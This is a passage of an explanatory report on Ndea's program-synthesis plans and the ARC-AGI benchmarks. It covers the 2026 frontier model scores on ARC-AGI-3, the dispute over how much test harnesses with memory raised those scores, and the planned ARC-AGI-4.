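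Some readers called the method brute force in comments on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works. He replied that sampling at random from all possible programs would work much less well, and that people differ from GPT-4o here "in degree rather than in kind". He also accepted that he deserved some of the credit, since he had spent much of his time on the prompts and on making the grids easier to read. An updated version of the method scored 36% with about 256 programs per puzzle, close to what the original had scored with some 5,000 before revision.

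The two descriptions are compatible. Most of the score came from sampling, checking and revising, but the search worked only because GPT-4o's guesses were good, and better guesses meant much less searching. The experiment supports the method in the founders' talk, but it gives less support to the idea that the method requires a new kind of AI system, because an ordinary commercial LLM guided the search.

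### What Ndea announced

The founders announced Ndea in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Knoop gave up his role as head of AI at Zapier. The name combines the Greek terms *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning).

Ndea says on its home page that deep learning's problems are fundamental and that small improvements will not fix them. It describes program synthesis as a search for programs that "perfectly explain observed data" and that generalize much better after only a few examples. It compares the field's maturity in 2025 to that of deep learning around 2012. According to Ndea, every frontier lab is starting to explore program synthesis, but most consider it a small part of what AGI needs, whereas Ndea considers it as important as deep learning.

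After developing AGI, Ndea wants to build a "factory" that invents and commercialises new ideas, compressing the next 100 years of scientific progress into 50 or even 10. The company names drug discovery, sustainable energy, robotics and space exploration as known frontiers, and expects more from unknown ones.

The claim about learning from few examples holds for tasks like the mirror puzzle, but only if the system has the right building blocks. If its language has no mirror operation, the system must build one from smaller parts, which makes the program longer and the search much larger. If engineers add the operation by hand, they supply prior knowledge, which counts against the system in Chollet's formula. The system can instead build its own library by saving useful pieces of programs it has already found, as the DreamCoder system does. Scientific data pose another problem because measurements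 contain errors, and a program that fits the data perfectly also reproduces those errors.

Ndea's home page does not mention o3. In the passage that Willison quotes, Chollet guessed that o3 searches through chains of thought, and added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in 2023 at research on the same idea. In April 2025 both founders appeared on *Chasing Real AGI*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. According to its description, they explained how models like o3 "mark a step change in capabilities".

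The implications of o3 for Ndea's plan have to be inferred. If Chollet's guess was right, o3 was evidence that guided search works, but also that a much larger company already had a version of it. If OpenAI had only extended its reinforcement learning, as Nathan Lambert thought, o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 without the kind of search that Ndea considers essential. In that case, it also nearly met the condition that Chollet's defender set under Greenblatt's post.

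### Staff, funding and research so far

Y Combinator lists Ndea in its Winter 2026 batch, with a founding year of 2024 and a team of 15. Neither the listing nor Ndea's home page gives a funding figure.

Hocquette (2026), a researcher at Ndea, says in the recruitment message *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea* that the company works on ARC and combines logic-based reasoning with guided search. Its long-term aim is automated scientific discovery. Ndea was hiring one specialist in symbolic reasoning and another in using deep learning to guide the search.

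In spring 2026 Chollet described the project in more radical terms. Ndea's account on X quotes him as saying that the company is trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using something called symbolic descent. The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works because a small change to a parameter usually has a small effect. Searching for a program lacks a comparable guide, because even a small change to a program can alter its output completely.

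Chollet's remarks come from a Y Combinator podcast. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the episode, symbolic descent is meant to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, on the principle that shorter models generalize better. These descriptions do not explain how symbolic descent finds such a model. The job advertisement suggests that the system still uses neural networks to guide the search.

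Ndea's posts from January to June 2026 announce podcast episodes and job openings, but no research results. Its most visible output is *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast in which researchers discuss papers on program synthesis. In one episode, Hocquette discusses a paper on a method that makes symbolic learning more efficient by representing problems differently. The reference list of *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) dates that paper to August 2024, before Ndea's launch. The company may have made progress in private, but outsiders have no ARC score or technical report to judge it by.

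### AlexNot and the limits of cheap search

Evidence on symbolic search has to come from outside Ndea. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that attempts ARC puzzles without a neural network. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search to look for the program that best compresses the examples. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search, where Ndea would use a neural network.

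AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.6%, according to ARC Prize, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot had a slight advantage because its puzzles were public and the competition entry's were secret, but this matters little given that the competition entry cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle.

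Because AlexNot uses so little compute, Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24.0%. Together the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two figures may come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Another version of AlexNot rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, biology and business, a small example of the scientific work Ndea hopes to automate.

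The paper shows that symbolic search can take very little compute and can complement a neural network, but not that it can compete alone. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 2026 ARC Prize results, and the best reached 91.25%. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they describe AlexNot as a proof of concept.

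### Will general-purpose models do the search themselves?

The most serious threat to Ndea's plan may be that LLMs learn to do this kind of search. In 2024, a commenter on Greenblatt's post described how developers could collect the programs that a search finds, train an LLM on them together with the grids, and eventually train it to solve puzzles without code. A less drastic version is a coding agent, an LLM that writes code, runs it and corrects it after seeing the result, much as Greenblatt's software made GPT-4o do. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was writing compact symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize posts quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

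If this continues, Ndea may have no advantage in providing program search, even if its founders are right that AI needs it. The large labs already have deep learning models that can guide the search, and an interpreter to run the programs costs almost nothing.

Chollet addressed part of this objection on the podcast. According to Summify, he said coding agents do well because code can be tested automatically, which gives them a reliable training signal. This can make them more useful without giving them fluid intelligence. He also said Ndea wants to replace the foundation with models that need far less data, run more cheaply and generalize better, rather than build a coding agent or add a layer to LLMs.

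This reply is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but in making it he gives up much of the founders' 2024 argument that LLMs could not solve such problems without a change of direction. The case for Ndea now depends more on efficiency, and a lab that can afford the data and computing power may not care how efficiently its model learned. Efficiency would matter most where data are scarce and nobody can generate more, which is true of some of the scientific questions Ndea wants to answer.

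Ndea's home page calls the plan's chance of success "low, but not zero", and Summify reports that Chollet puts it at around 10–15%. He argues that older, neglected methods such as genetic algorithms might produce comparable breakthroughs if they received the kind of investment that LLMs do. That is a reasonable case for funding a few labs like Ndea even if each will probably fail, but it is no reason to expect LLMs to stop improving.

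## ARC-AGI-3 and the frontier models of 2026

LLM-based systems did keep improving, and the founders' own tests measured how fast. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first test, but many of its puzzles combine several rules or use a rule whose effect depends on the context. The foundation also tried these puzzles on more people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

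The version of o3 that OpenAI released in spring 2025 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of scores. Models took less than sixteen months to reach that level on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the five years before o3-preview came close to it on ARC-AGI-1.

Knoop reviewed the year's progress in December, in ARC Prize (2025). The best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Knoop credited most of the progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, tests it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. The start-up Poetiq had put such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Knoop thought long chains of thought work in much the same way, because the model proposes and rechecks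 answers as it writes.

He thought AI could now reliably automate a task if the underlying model contained enough knowledge of the field and there was a way to check the answers. But its reasoning was "tied to model knowledge", which he did not think was true of human reasoning. He named separating reasoning from knowledge as one of the missing ideas, and expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. Machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were, he wrote, "still well within the realm of science fiction".

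### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It consists of small turn-based video games, each with several levels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at every turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal moves. The player is not told what the shapes are, what the moves do, or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to learn the rules of movement and combat by trial and error.

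ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. Exploring is the biggest change from the earlier tests, because their grid puzzles came with all the evidence, while a player in a game has to decide which evidence to collect.

To find out how well people do, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed.

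### Scoring by moves

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with a human baseline, which is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. It then combines the results across all the games. Only a system that completes every level in no more moves than the baseline gets 100%.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a game has three levels, with baselines of 10, 20 and 30 moves. A system completes the first level in 8 moves and the second in 40, but never completes the third. If the credit for a completed level is the baseline divided by the system's moves, capped at 100%, the system gets 100%, 50% and 0%. Its average is 50%, although it completed 67% of the levels. A rule that penalised wasted moves more heavily would put the average below 50%.

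The number of moves is meant to represent experience, the E in Chollet's formula, because a player learns about a game only by acting in it. Knoop described action efficiency as learning efficiency and was pleased that people and AI could now be formally compared on it. But the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything a model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include under priors. It also leaves out thinking, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without losing credit.

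The human baseline is also open to question. The foundation paid people for completing games, with no bonus for using few moves, so players probably pressed buttons just to find out what they did. More careful players might have set a harder standard. But the median excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, which makes the baseline more demanding than a typical person's performance.

Different failures can also produce the same score. A system might get 30% by solving a few levels efficiently or by solving most of them with many wasted moves.

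### The scores and the harness dispute

The best verified score at launch was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when the foundation studied their mistakes that spring. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

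OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved old problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor performance to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI used its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off, Sol's score tripled. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official runs.

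ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard set-up, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

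| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the foundation's 4 December results. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's table, which gives one score per model. For Fable 5.2, this is evidently the score with the adapter.

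Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", far more than it scored on the standard harness at the maximum setting. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, but much of the press compared them directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW's own first report had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. ARC Prize's table puts 7.78% and 99.95% in one column, which can lead readers to make the same mistake.

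OpenAI has the better argument about what its models can do. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the human baseline includes an advantage that the standard harness takes away from the models. The adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, and any developer can use the features behind it. Knoop himself predicted in December 2025 that companies would move general harness improvements into their commercial products. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

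Harnesses that do more than preserve memory face a different objection, which is that their engineers may have supplied part of the intelligence, as in Chollet's example of the chess program. For example, Schema, a harness that Zeng and colleagues built at the lab Impossible Research, directs a model to behave like a physicist. The model decides which objects and quantities matter in the picture, then writes a program that predicts how each move will change them. It checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan.

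GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without Schema and 95.4% with it. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99%. These are the builders' own figures, and because the games were public, the builders could have adjusted Schema to suit them. They also reran every game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The reruns helped, but they can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%, since Sol was already at its maximum setting when it scored 13%. The model could evidently do much better than its official score once people had told it how to approach the task.

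### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that people would still use actions more efficiently than AI, and that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. But Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that only brute-force methods waste moves in the way it expected. Once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

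Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The claim is fair when efficiency is measured in moves, but it does not extend to other kinds of efficiency. The foundation estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

OpenAI went further and used the score to declare the start of an AGI era, according to TNW. Knoop disagreed, saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation agreed with Knoop, and had said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. It reasons that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, much as Chollet had described o3.

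Independent tests give some support to Knoop's caution. Astra and the model it replaced both scored 61 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Astra hallucinated less and did better at long office tasks, but got worse at some others, including reasoning over long documents. An eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 with no overall gain on the index casts equal doubt on any claim that Astra had become generally more intelligent and on the idea that ARC-AGI-3 measures general intelligence.

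### Did training win, or symbols?

Astra may have succeeded because more and better training alone gave an LLM the abilities the founders said LLMs lacked. Or it may have succeeded by doing what the founders had recommended, building an explicit symbolic model of each new problem.

The best evidence for the second reading is in Astra's notes. In a game called s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A note from another game records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it is facing, and that it is carrying nothing. Astra invented this notation as it played, and ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and dense. Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5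 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". By October ARC Prize was describing leading systems in similar terms, calling them "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic" in its announcement of a research summit at MIT.

Schema is stronger evidence than the notes because it shows how the same model performs when it has to write and test programs. However, Schema also gives the model a better memory of the game, and OpenAI had tripled Sol's score by improving memory alone. Some of Schema's gain probably comes from better memory too.

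ARC Prize calls the notes an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language, and no computer runs them, so they are not the checkable programs that Chollet had in mind. Astra writes runnable programs when it can. In a separate experiment with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it built a maze solver, then a combat solver and a model of the patrols. But it scored its 99.9% without a code interpreter, and its reasoning in that run was hidden, so outsiders cannot tell how far it relied on symbolic models like those in its notes.

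OpenAI's account supports the first reading. The company attributes Astra to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, roughly the ingredients that Patel's optimistic friends had named in 2024. No one gave Astra the language of building blocks that a traditional program-synthesis system would require. If it learned to invent its own, then training produced the ability to put together a new program for a new problem, which Chollet had said LLMs lack.

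The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Schema shows how much a system can gain from explicit models of a problem, so the founders were right that such models are very useful, but they were wrong to think that LLMs would have to be replaced before AI could build them. Marcus thinks the key open question is how robust Astra's ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. If OpenAI trained it on many similar games, part of its success would come from the knowledge coverage that Knoop described in 2025. Even so, the models from Google and Anthropic reached almost the same scores within ten weeks, so the method doesn't depend on a secret that only OpenAI has.

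### The December results and ARC-AGI-4

The results of 4 December 2026 also covered the competition for offline programs. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, earning what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but nobody claimed that test's $700,000 grand prize.

Two other results bear on the founders' argument. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, more than ten times the released o3's score, so size is clearly not the only way to improve. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for a research paper in which they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done in a game and let it search that record with code. Their method again suggests that better memory can greatly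 improve an existing model's performance.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the test will target an "invention gap" by setting tasks that require new ideas, whereas earlier tests could be solved with known ones. The organisers accept that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. They mention OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

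That concession leaves less for the new test to measure than the name suggests. Many people would say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must contain new ideas, so the foundation will have to explain what it means by invention. It will also have to decide whether to keep the principle that its tasks should be easy for ordinary people, because inventing something new is hard. If ordinary people also find ARC-AGI-4 hard, a low score for AI would no longer show the gap between humans and AI that Chollet proposed to measure.
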